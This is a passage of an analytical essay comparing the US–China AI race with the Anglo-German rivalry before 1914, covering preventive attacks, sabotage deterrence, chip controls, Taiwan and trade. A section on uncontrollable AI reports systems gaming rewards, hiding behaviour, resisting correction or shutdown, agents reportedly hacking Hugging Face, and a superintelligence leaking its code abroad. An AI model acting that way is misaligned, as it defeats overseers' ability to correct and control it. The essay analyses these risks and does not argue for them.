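| Doubtful about the danger | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Convinced of the danger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 36% |
| Convinced, but an attack would achieve little | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 7% |

Moderate doubts on each point together make an attack look very unattractive. But a government can also be mistaken about *r*. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state might persuade itself that its rival would not use nuclear weapons in response to a small attack. A frightened government that overestimated the danger and underestimated the risk of escalation could attack when, on an accurate assessment, it should have waited.

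Mueller therefore advises the United States not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI, though he admits that companies seeking investment have more influence over such claims than the government does. The newsletter Import AI describes a related dilemma, in which policymakers need to understand powerful AI but may have more reason to consider an attack if they come to believe in it.

### Would an attack work?

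*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions would push a state towards attacking. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely, and that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

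That second finding makes sense because a state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked and might feel safer from retaliation, while a state without it would be risking war over a forecast. A state with AGI that attacked to keep its position would also resemble the ruling power in Allison's theory. However, some historical evidence goes against this finding. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its atomic monopoly, and Britain had earlier rejected Fisher's proposal.

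An attack on a large AI industry would probably only delay it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage would stop a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine a war against a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. States that have bombed nuclear programmes, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, have so far chosen opponents without nuclear weapons. Data centres are already targets in war. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither host country has nuclear weapons.

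China may not want to attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI but wanted to use AI as a powerful tool. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is not the guiding aim, as it is in Silicon Valley. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case it would do better to spy on American laboratories than to damage them.

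Some of the most explicit discussion of a first strike concerns an American attack on China. In a report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. He thinks it should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China came close to AGI first. Chinese planners can read these proposals, which give them a reason to prepare for an American attack even if they don't want to launch one themselves.

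### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, a doctrine they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try. They consider sabotage relatively easy and believe the great powers already deter each other this way. They combine the doctrine with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

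The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a government has to respond to a nuclear attack it could hardly miss. To deter a bid for superintelligence, however, a government has to act before the project succeeds, based on its own judgement about research it can't fully see.

A RAND researcher makes three objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Models also improve gradually through releases and experiments, so there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and a government that waited for clear proof of superintelligence might have waited too long.

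Announcing a red line would not entirely solve the problem. Mueller points out that an opponent can safely move close to a precise red line, while a vague one may be less credible. Threats of retaliation may also fail to deter covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who was responsible. However, attacks small enough to hide may not do much damage.

Mueller also makes an observation that partly supports the doctrine. A state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry if the leader's suffered more, so its threat to sabotage the leader would be quite believable. But the leader could not deter it merely by threatening to do the same in return, and might consider something worse.

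The doctrine also depends on each side's AI remaining vulnerable. Mueller notes that making the American AI industry vulnerable enough would be difficult because it is large, has many duplicate facilities and is mostly privately owned. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the industry more resilient instead, so that the United States could avoid disaster however AI developed. This seems the safer aim because it doesn't require anyone to judge correctly when to attack, although a leading country whose AI no one can sabotage may frighten its rivals more.

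### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest consider how the United States might reduce that fear. It could commit not to threaten other countries' survival even if it became strong enough to do so. This runs into the commitment problem, because the promise would have to hold after the United States had gained an enormous advantage. A penalty for breaking it that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. American leaders could also change, or come to want more once they could take it.

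Patell and Guest accept that a promise of restraint would be hard to make credible if a rival were certain that only the United States would acquire such power. But a rival with realistic doubts about this would need less reassurance, and might need it only until it expected to catch up. Even an imperfect promise could help, because in the calculation above, halving *u*, the chance that the leader would use its advantage to destroy its rival, would halve the risk of nuclear war that the rival would accept.

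### Chip controls as prevention without war

Like a preventive attack, US export controls are meant to slow a rival's progress before it becomes more dangerous. The controls are far less risky because they destroy nothing and Washington can reverse them.

The newest restrictions target chips Chinese developers rent abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. But the United States has not tightened its controls consistently. Rendall and colleagues cite the decision to allow some Nvidia H200 chips into China as a sign that Washington is not fully committed to a race.

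In April 2023 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, called the controls "tailored measures" and rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade". But in September 2022, shortly before the first major controls on AI chips, he had said the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from the earlier speech that the aim was to keep China behind.

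The controls seem to slow Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder has blamed their lag on a shortage of computing power. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

Keeping China behind in AI makes it less likely that Washington will face a Chinese breakthrough and consider bombing data centres, but it also widens the gap that might frighten Beijing. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941, when they began a war that proved disastrous for them.

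That comparison probably overstates the present danger. The American oil embargo of 1941 threatened to immobilise Japan's navy, which was using up reserves it could not replace. China's armed forces can operate without the newest Nvidia chips, Chinese factories are making more chips, and China can retaliate by withholding minerals. The comparison would be more worrying if Chinese leaders came to believe that computing power would soon decide whether their country could defend itself.

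Brundage suggests using access to chips to enforce common safety and security standards. Only countries that accepted the standards and let others verify their compliance could buy advanced chips. Beijing might still object to the inspections, but it could end the restrictions by complying, which it cannot do if their purpose is simply to preserve an American lead.

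## What does the Anglo-German comparison leave out?

The comparison's largest omission is AI that its makers cannot control, a danger both rivals share. It also draws attention away from third parties, although war in 1914 began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Taiwan could play a similar part today, which makes war more likely than a comparison of two rivals suggests. AI is easier to copy than a battleship, which probably makes war less likely. Trade and private companies could make war more or less likely. Several writers prefer other precedents, and these lead to quite different advice for Washington.

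### AI that its makers cannot control

The Anglo-German comparison leaves out the risk of losing control of the technology itself. A British admiral in 1909 worried about how many dreadnoughts Germany would build, not about whether their crews could control them. Britain would have been safer if a German battleship had blown up in harbour, but an accident with a very capable AI system could harm the rival as much as the country that built it. Rendall and colleagues count this as the third risk of an AI race, after losing the race and setting off a war, and the only one that earlier arms races did not have.

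The risk arises because developers cannot specify everything they want a system to do, so they reward behaviour that looks right. The system may find unintended ways to earn the reward, or learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Rendall and colleagues see evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cite reports on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. A much more capable system might hide such behaviour and resist correction, since almost any goal is easier to reach when the system has more resources and nobody can switch it off. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40% gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such a system might not succeed in gaining power.

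A race leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued instead that a healthy lead would give the United States time to work on safety. But Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival would be least tempted to attack if the race were close enough that it thought it could still win, and then the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

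They also argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If a superintelligence could overpower any army, as advocates of racing assume, it could also overpower its owner's army if it escaped control. Advocates also have to assume that AI would improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, but the faster it improves, the less time there is to test ways of controlling it. Even a system that stayed under control would let the few people in charge of it overrule their own country's courts and legislature, a power that Tirpitz did not gain from his fleet.

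Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint if the other is also restrained. The table shows their illustrative payoffs, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(In their own table, the numbers fit this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

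If China holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so with these payoffs, very little trust in China is enough to justify it.

That result depends on valuing a win alone at only 2. A government before 1914 could reasonably have valued sole command of the sea above an agreed balance. Suppose that winning the AI race alone would be worth 12 if the system stayed under control and nothing if it escaped. If the probability of escape is *q*, winning alone is worth 12(1 − *q*), which falls below 10 once *q* exceeds about 17%. A government that put the risk at 5% would still race, even against a rival it fully trusted. The shared danger therefore changes behaviour only if governments believe it is large.

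Fear of the rival can also outweigh fear of losing control of one's own superintelligence. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance that a superintelligence it built would escape and threaten human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build one that either escapes or gives China a decisive advantage. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the risk from China to below 10%, which is why Katzke and Futerman stress verification.

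It is unclear whether the risk of losing control of AI makes war more or less likely. No country gains if its rival loses control of an AI system, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Britain had no comparable reason to help Germany build more reliable battleships. But a government that thought a rival's AI project was reckless would have a reason to attack the project even if it trusted the rival's intentions.

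A defender of the comparison can answer that the governments of 1914 also lost control of something dangerous to all of them. Nye recounts that the Kaiser asked Moltke to confine the German mobilisation to the east. Moltke replied that changing the timetables would leave him with a disorganised mass instead of an army. The war that followed destroyed the German, Austro-Hungarian and Russian empires. This is a useful warning that governments can head towards a shared disaster, but the timetables had no aims of their own, and the Kaiser could have insisted on changing them.

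### From Serbia to Taiwan

The Anglo-German comparison leaves out the dispute that started the war, to which neither Britain nor Germany was a party. Nye writes that Austria-Hungary wanted to weaken Serbia before Slavic nationalism pulled the empire apart. The Balkan states had driven out the Ottomans in 1912, and some hoped to do the same to the Austrians. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austrian chief of staff, said the monarchy went to war because it "had been seized by the throat," not to avenge the archduke. Germany and Russia then entered the war to support their partners, and Britain entered last.

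Taiwan is the most obvious place for a similar crisis. China claims the island, and the United States arms it. Taiwan also produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, whereas Serbia had nothing as valuable to the great powers' industries. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

Corcyra, a lesser city in the quarrels before the Peloponnesian War, is a closer match for Taiwan in this respect. According to Nye, its envoys told the Athenians that only Athens, Corcyra and Corinth had considerable navies. They argued that Athens would have to fight two fleets if Corinth took over Corcyra, but would have two fleets of its own if it allied with Corcyra. The Athenians accepted, although it meant breaking their truce. Corcyra's ships mattered to both sides because they could change the balance of power, as Taiwan's chip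 factories could today. In Powell's terms, the disputed thing is itself a source of power, which makes a bargain harder to keep.

However, Taiwan's chip factories would be much harder to take over than a fleet, because they need machines and materials from countries that would probably stop supplying them after an invasion. An invasion would be more likely to cut off everyone's supply of the chips than to secure them for China. This would badly hurt American AI companies, which own most of the world's computing power. A Chinese government that thought it was losing the AI race might see that harm as an advantage, though its own economy would suffer too.

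Taiwan also differs from Austria-Hungary because it is not seeking a chance to attack its neighbour, and an army cannot reach it by land. But other countries would quickly have to choose sides in a war over Taiwan. *China Is a Declining Power—and That's the Problem* (Brands and Beckley, 2021) reports that Japan has agreed to back the United States if China attacks the island.

Allison does consider third parties. In *How America and China Could Stumble to War*, published in The National Interest, he writes that a clash with or between allies might start a war. He also imagines a conflict escalating because China keeps conventional and nuclear missiles in the same places. China mistakes an American attack on the conventional missiles for an attempt to destroy the nuclear ones, and fires a nuclear missile into an empty stretch of ocean. This means the rivalry explains why a crisis would spread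 more than why it would start, and preventing one requires attention to Taiwan itself. On balance, the third parties missing from the Anglo-German comparison make war more likely than it suggests.

### Trade then and supply chains now

The comparison only partly leaves out trade. Allison uses the close ties between Britain and Germany to show that commerce cannot guarantee peace, but commerce did have some influence. Nye writes that French and German bankers lobbied against war during the Agadir crisis of 1911, and the Kaiser pulled back. In 1914 bankers and businessmen failed to prevent war, although they again resisted strongly and Grey worried about getting the London bankers to accept a declaration of war.

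The United States and China depend on each other in a different way than Britain and Germany did. Britain and Germany could make most of what they bought from each other or find it elsewhere at a higher price, though khaki dye was an exception. The United States and China now rely on parts and materials that very few suppliers can provide, and replacing a chip factory or a refinery takes years. *The Dangers of Peak China* (Beckley, 2023) lists telecommunications networks, computer chips, medical supplies and rare earth minerals among the "chokepoints" that Beijing wants to monopolise. China has weak points too, and in an interview with Tufts Now (2026), Beckley mentions its need for foreign customers and for imported oil, food and some advanced technology.

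Mutual dependence makes war more expensive for the United States and China, but it also lets each hurt the other without fighting. The Lowy Institute (2026) objects that the idea of the trap suits military confrontation between territorial powers, whereas today's rivalry also involves trade and semiconductors. Economic conflict can lead to military conflict, however. Losing American oil made Japan's rulers more willing to fight before their attack in 1941. The Belfer Center quotes Dean Acheson, a later secretary of state, as saying that nobody in Washington had realised that those rulers regarded the conquest of Asia as a matter of their regime's survival.

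Whether trade restrains a government therefore depends on whether the government expects the trade to continue. Brands and Beckley write that before 1914 Britain and France were blocking Germany's access to oil and iron ore. If they are right, Germany had some reason to doubt that peace would keep its factories supplied. The United States and China are both trying to depend less on each other, which will make each harder to coerce but also leave each with less to lose from a war. The effect of economic ties is unclear, and Allison is right to warn against relying on them.

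### How long can a lead last?

AI capabilities can spread between rivals more easily than battleships could. Germany began building its own dreadnoughts in 1907, a year after Britain introduced the type, but it still had to pay for and build every ship. AI developers can learn from rivals' published research, or download an open-weight model and adapt it. They can also use distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This may require no more access than a customer account.

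Espionage could close a gap even faster. Katzke and Futerman worry most about the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A thief would get the trained model without paying to train it. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. A government could cut an AI project's computers off from the internet and watch its staff closely, but this would cost money and drive away talented people. Moving the work to one secure site would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

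In the simple model used earlier, where capability doubles every four months, an eight-month lead makes the leader four times as capable as its rival. If the rival steals each new AI model after two months, the leader is only about 1.4 times as capable. The rival would still need enough chips to run the stolen model widely, so China's shortage of computing power would still matter.

Copying shortens the lead, which gives the country behind less reason to attack and so probably makes war less likely. But Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader gains little from racing if spying works, and that a frightened rival may turn to force if the leader's security is good enough to stop the spies. Copying also spreads systems that nobody knows how to control. Rendall and colleagues cite a suggestion that a superintelligence might send its code to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate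 the world.

A defender of the comparison can point to Germany's dye makers, who began as copiers but built a lasting lead because rivals could not easily match their chemists and laboratories. American companies may have a similar advantage in chips and data centres. If so, copying will slow the change in the balance of power but not prevent it.

Private firms build the most capable AI and mostly decide for themselves what to develop. Private shipyards also built battleships, but they worked to a navy's orders. The effect of AI companies' independence on the risk of war is unclear, because they may sell a rival country what their own government would rather keep, or lobby for a race that profits them.

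### Britain gives way to the United States

In his later summary for the Belfer Center, Allison says he has identified nine possible "avenues of escape" from the trap, though none yet fully convinces him. Britain's peaceful acceptance of American power is the most encouraging precedent in his list for anyone who fears a repeat of 1914, because Britain was also the ruling power in the rivalry with Germany and the two cases overlap in time.

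Peace between Britain and the United States was not certain. In late 1895 the United States intervened in a border dispute between Britain and Venezuela, and fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, told his finance minister that war with America soon had become "something more than a possibility". He later regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could have kept the United States at a manageable size.

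Britain made concessions to the United States over territory in Canada and Latin America, fishing rights and the future Panama Canal. The historian Anne Orde, quoted by the Belfer Center, writes that by the end of 1903 Britain had accepted American supremacy from Venezuela to Alaska and received nothing in return. Britain had more dangerous rivals closer to home, a large empire to defend and no potential allies in the Americas. In 1904 the navy's professional head thought that Britain could not avoid a humiliating defeat in a war with the United States, and that preparing for one was "an utter waste of time". Britain benefited from the policy after 1914, when American supplies, loans and eventually troops helped it defeat Germany.

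Applied to China, this precedent would favour American concessions in East Asia and perhaps letting China lead in some technologies. But the United States is in a stronger position than Britain was, because it has allies near China and no larger threat closer to home forcing it to withdraw. Britain also gave up things it could manage without, whereas Chinese control of Taiwan would put 23 million people under Beijing's rule and endanger the main supply of advanced chips. The British case shows that a ruling power can step back without disaster, but most of the conditions that made this attractive to Britain are missing today.

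### Containing the Soviet Union

The Cold War is a precedent for combining a harder line with negotiation. The United States resisted Soviet expansion for four decades without fighting the Soviet Union directly, though wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan killed millions. The Belfer Center lists several explanations for why the superpowers never fought each other. Most historians credit the fear of nuclear destruction, while others emphasise the distance between the two countries, reconnaissance that reduced misunderstandings, or shared limits on how they competed. Arms control talks later built some trust, beginning with the SALT treaty of 1972.

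For AI, this would mean keeping chip controls in place for a long time while negotiating limits on the most dangerous systems. It would also require patience. In the 1960s, Paul Samuelson's economics textbook predicted that Soviet output would overtake America's by the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union did overtake the United States in military spending and in iron and steel production, but its total output never came close to doing so. If the United States had gone to war to keep its economic lead, it would have fought to prevent something that was not going to happen.

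The Cold War precedent for containing China has two weaknesses. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, so cutting the Soviet economy off from Western technology cost Americans much less than a similar policy towards China would. Washington and Moscow could also count each other's missile silos by satellite, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has an equally good way to see how capable the other's AI is. Containment might still work, but there would be more frequent disputes over trade and more uncertainty about who was ahead.

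### A power past its peak

Brands and Beckley accept that a rising China is disruptive, but think a China that has stopped rising would be more dangerous, because a country that expects to be stronger later should postpone a fight. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is US War With China Inevitable?* makes the same point, arguing that too few American scholars ask why a rising power would not just wait. Brands and Beckley describe a "peaking power trap", in which a state that has risen for a long time sees decline ahead and tries to take what it can while it still has the strength.

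*The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley, 2023) examines every case from the past 150 years in which a fast-growing great power went through a long economic slowdown, and finds that none became milder. Most repressed dissent at home and expanded abroad in search of markets and raw materials. Russia, for example, sent around 170,000 soldiers to occupy Manchuria after a slump at the turn of the twentieth century, which led to its war with Japan. Japan's growth fell from 6.1% a year between 1904 and 1919 to 1.8% in the 1920s, and its army seized Manchuria in 1931.

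Expansion does not always lead to a great-power war. The United States also expanded after its long boom ended in the 1880s, but Britain gave way. France sent troops to its former African colonies in the 1970s without fighting another great power. Beckley thinks much depends on whether foreign markets stay open and whether the government is democratic. When Japan's postwar boom faded in the 1970s, it could rely on trade and investment instead of conquest.

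Germany in 1914 only partly fits Brands and Beckley's theory. They rightly stress Germany's fear of Russia and of encirclement, but German industry was still growing quickly, so it was not in the kind of economic slowdown that Beckley studied. They include Germany by adding another cause of the same danger, in which a rising power frightens its neighbours into an alliance against it. The addition is historically reasonable, but it makes the theory easier to fit to any ambitious country with enemies.

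Those who expect China's rise to stall point to official growth, which fell from 14% in 2007 to 6% in 2019, and to a projected loss of 200 million working-age people between 2020 and 2050. The China Leadership Monitor notes that other Asian countries have also made China less likely to get its way over territory by spending on defence and cooperating with each other. However, Agee (2025) finds that China has clearly risen by the usual measures. AI also complicates the forecast. It could make a shrinking workforce matter less by replacing workers, but a growing American lead in AI could make Chinese leaders more pessimistic.

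The theory also implies that the danger will come sooner. Those who expect China to rise slowly to primacy place the greatest risk around the middle of the century (Responsible Statecraft, 2022). Brands and Beckley predicted in 2021 that China would be strongly tempted to use force against Taiwan within ten years. China has not attacked, but it is too early to call the forecast wrong, because they expected the military balance to favour China most in the late 2020s. However, Beckley has since told Tufts Now that older and more indebted societies may be less willing to support military adventures.

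He advises placing missile launchers and armed drones near Taiwan immediately, even if that means giving up better weapons later. He wants economic controls only in critical sectors, and would let China waste money on bad foreign loans and aircraft carriers. A Tufts University commentary describes this as more cautious than the book he wrote with Brands. But a military build-up can itself make a rival feel that time is running out, as Russia's did in Germany. Deploying the weapons quickly reduces that risk, since China would have less time to act before they arrived, but does not remove it.

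### The illusion of a short war

In *The Real Thucydides Trap* (2026), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that no power transition was under way before the Peloponnesian War. Athens dominated the sea and Sparta dominated the land. This balance had been stable for a decade, and both cities knew it. They went to war anyway because each thought it could win quickly without facing the other's main force. Rovner had already made this argument in 2017 for Good Authority.

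Athens planned to stay behind its walls and raid the Spartan coast, probably hoping to start a slave revolt. The Athenian treasury could pay for only three years of fighting, but the war lasted 27. Sparta hoped to lure the Athenians out to battle and to borrow the Persian navy, but the Athenians stayed inside and the Persians were not interested.

Rovner thinks the United States and China are making the same mistake. China is strongest on land and the United States at sea, so neither has an obvious way to defeat the other. Yet both plan to blind the enemy in the first days with cyberattacks and precise missiles, and both expect AI to help them decide and strike faster. According to a March 2026 RAND study he cites, Chinese military writers hope AI will direct many weapons at once. Recent American operations may have encouraged similar confidence. But Iran did not give in after American forces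 bombed more than 13,000 targets, and China is far stronger than Iran.

Rovner's argument fits 1914 at least as well as Allison's does. Britain was the sea power and Germany the land power, and Nye describes a "cult of the offensive" among military leaders who expected rapid attacks to succeed. The weapons of the time actually favoured the defence. Rovner's argument explains why a balance that should discourage war may fail to do so, but not why a crisis arises. He would be wrong if AI really did allow a rapid victory, though a government would have little chance to test this before fighting.

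Rovner recommends less public boasting about American technology and regular contact between junior officers, who could discuss how wars come to last longer than anyone planned. He also favours covert operations, including cyber operations that the target is meant to notice, because they would make each side doubt its own complicated plans. This last proposal is risky, and Rendall and colleagues warn that undetected cyberattacks could lead two governments to enter a war that both expect to win. Rovner would answer that the target is supposed to detect the operations he proposes, but a government that found one intrusion might reasonably fear that it had missed others.

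These readings lead to different choices about the same problems. The entries for the first two precedents are inferences from the history.

| Reading | Chips and other technology | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States | Accept Chinese leadership in some fields | Look for concessions that Washington can afford |
| United States and Soviet Union | Keep controls for decades and negotiate limits | Deter an attack and avoid direct fighting |
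| Brands and Beckley's peaking power | Control critical sectors without choking the economy | Deploy available weapons now |
| Rovner's short-war illusion | Distrust claims that AI will bring a quick victory | Convince both armed forces that a war would be long |

Washington could follow some of this advice at the same time, for example by holding talks between junior officers while arming Taiwan. But it could not both withdraw from China's neighbourhood, as Britain withdrew from America's, and rapidly build up its forces there. The choice depends partly on whether Chinese leaders expect to be stronger in ten years, and they may disagree about this.

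## Can talk of a trap make conflict more likely?

Talk of a trap could make conflict more likely by leading each government to expect hostility and prepare for it, since the other may then see those preparations as hostile. Steve Chan makes this argument against Allison, and German thinking before 1914 gives it some support. The effect is hard to prove because people also talk about traps when relations are already bad. In AI, the idea of a race is probably more harmful than the idea of a trap because it gives governments a reason to hurry.

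### How Xi has used the phrase

Xi Jinping has discussed the trap with American audiences since at least 2015. In Seattle on 22 September that year, he urged both countries to base their judgements on facts, not on hearsay or paranoia, according to China Daily's English text (2015). He then denied that the "so-called Thucydides trap" existed, but warned that major countries that kept making "mistakes of strategic miscalculation" might "create such traps for themselves". The Lowy Institute noted that he was directly addressing a Western debate about China's rise.

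China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised the same visit differently, reporting Xi as saying that the two countries needed to avoid falling into the trap. That seems inconsistent with saying that the trap doesn't exist. Xi probably meant that war between two powers isn't inevitable, but that their own mistakes might lead to it.

Barack Obama brought up the trap himself two days after the Seattle speech, when he met Xi at Blair House in Washington. Wu and Zhang (2015) report in *Xi eyes on trust at Blair House* that Obama did not agree there was such a trap and thought the two countries could manage their differences. They wrote for China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in showing the two presidents in agreement.

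Xi told Joe Biden in Peru in 2024 that the trap was not historically inevitable and that trying to contain China would fail, according to Anadolu's *Çin-ABD rekabetinde savaşla sonlanan "Tukidides Tuzağı" kavramı öne çıktı*. In Beijing on 14 May 2026, he asked Donald Trump whether their countries could overcome the trap and "create a new paradigm of major-country relations". Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Trump in Beijing* (2026) uses "overcome", as does the interpreter in Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026), though some English reports use "transcend".

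Trump took the question as a comment on American decline. Farrow and Fishel (2026), in *Trump responds to Xi's 'Thucydides Trap' comment about America's decline*, quote a social media post in which he wrote that Xi had meant the damage done under Biden and was "100% correct", but they found no sign that Xi had meant Biden. Trump added that he hoped relations with China would be "stronger and better than ever before". Marco Rubio, his secretary of state, was more guarded. In an interview around the time of the trip, he called China both America's top geopolitical challenge and its most important relationship to manage (Bernama, *Rubio Calls China 'Most Important' US Relationship To Manage*, 2026).

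At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi answered his own question about the Thucydides Trap by saying it "can be overcome". According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), he said this would require competition to stay within bounds and be "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle", and the two armed forces to talk regularly and get better at preventing crises. He called both countries leaders in AI and said they had a responsibility to keep it under human control. The Irish Times' *China's Xi tells Trump* (2026) described this as laying out terms for avoiding military conflict. In a speech quoted in Garekar's *Trump, Xi urge pursuit of common ground as they meet* (2026), Trump spoke instead of common interests, which he said had "even made us allies in World War II".

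### Reassurance, warning or a claim to status

Some observers think Xi wants to reassure the Americans. Ryan Swan, a conflict researcher in Bonn whom Anadolu cites, says the phrase helps present China as a responsible major power that can live peacefully with the United States. He thinks Beijing treats the trap as a danger to avoid, while some people in the West treat it as a forecast. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, also described the May visit as an effort to stabilise the relationship.

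Others hear a warning in the phrase "Thucydides Trap". Wortzel (2026) believes that Chinese leaders used the Beijing summit to tell the United States to make way for China's growing technical, economic and military power. The magazine Domino Theory argues that the phrase is really about Taiwan.

A third group thinks Xi is claiming status. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, wrote that Xi means China is rising and the United States is declining, and found it "kinda weird" that Trump let this pass. *Trump labeled 'weird' as Xi delivers blunt warning right to his face* (Hilden) quotes McFaul and the strategist Phillips O'Brien, who called the remark an insult. But in *It's Not That Xi Insults Trump Once*, O'Brien (2026) also calls it "just a dig" and worries more about what China is doing to American power. Wang (2026) offers a friendlier version of this reading in *How US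 and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*. Wang thinks much of China's rise has already happened, so the harder question is whether the two countries can accommodate each other's ambitions.

These readings are compatible. Allison's theory has only two roles, so a Chinese president who mentions the trap casts his country as the rising power, whatever else he means. An offer of peace with conditions is also a warning. The Seattle speech sounds most like reassurance, because Xi denied that the trap existed. In 2026 he treated it as real, which makes the other readings more plausible.

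The reactions show how easily a warning about war can become an argument about rank. Allison says a ruling power fears being overtaken. He does not say it must be in decline, but Trump and American critics of Xi concentrated on decline. Damage to their status is one of the things that may push governments towards war. But Trump's reply was friendly, and it would be a stretch to say the phrase did any harm on this occasion.

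### How a prediction could help to cause a war

Chan worries that analysts who call power transitions dangerous will affect how leaders handle them. In a roundtable with colleagues, DiCicco compares this to the Heisenberg effect, loosely the idea that measuring something disturbs it.

American officials who believe that a rising China will probably fight the United States might arm Taiwan faster and restrict more technology. Chinese officials might then conclude that the United States intends to hold China back, and arm too. Each government would then have better evidence for what it feared.

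Chan adds that leaders might fight because they believe a power transition is under way even if it isn't. This makes poor measures of national power dangerous, including the rankings of AI strength that suggest one country is about to overtake the other.

A variation on the previous section's trust dilemma shows when beliefs could have this effect. The table gives hypothetical payoffs to one government, and its rival faces the same choice.

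| | Rival holds back | Rival prepares for conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Government prepares for conflict | 8 | 4 |

If the government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and preparing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two governments that both put *p* at 75% will hold back. If talk of a trap lowers *p* to 60% on both sides and changes nothing else, both will prepare, and each will think it was right to distrust the other.

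With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the threshold was one in nine, so the same loss of trust would have made no difference. Talk also wouldn't matter if preparing were the better choice whatever the rival did. Talk has the most influence when trust is already close to the threshold at which a government stops relying on it.

Ayşe Zarakol, a political scientist at Cambridge, goes further in the same roundtable. She agrees with most of Chan's criticisms but argues that Allison could still prove right about the future if enough people find his model convincing. She gives the example of the sixteenth-century Safavid and Mughal empires, where great rulers claimed to be the "Lord of Conjunction", marked out by a meeting of Jupiter and Saturn. Court astrologers studied star charts and history carefully, and could cite Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan as earlier cases. Because rulers and subjects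 both accepted the premise, nobody could claim sovereignty without the title, and the conjunction did help to predict who ruled.

Zarakol calls such beliefs social facts. She thinks they include the idea that the world consists of great powers and that transitions between them bring conflict. Showing that Allison miscounted his cases will therefore achieve little while people accept this idea. She thinks the outcome depends less on skilled statecraft than on how far decision-makers, especially in China, think in these terms. If she is right, it matters that Xi has gone from denying the trap to discussing how to overcome it.

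The comparison with astrology is clever but limited. A court could make someone Lord of Conjunction by agreeing that he was, but states can't create missiles or chip factories by agreeing that they exist. In Fearon's model, a declining state can have good reason to attack even if its leaders don't know the concept of a power transition and judge their rival accurately. Beliefs can increase or reduce that danger, but they are not its only source.

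### The belief in inevitable war before 1914

Several German leaders before 1914 believed a European war was inevitable. In December 1912 Moltke told the Kaiser he considered war unavoidable, "and the sooner the better". Tirpitz wanted to wait another eighteen months, and no war immediately followed, so the belief did not lead directly to a decision to go to war.

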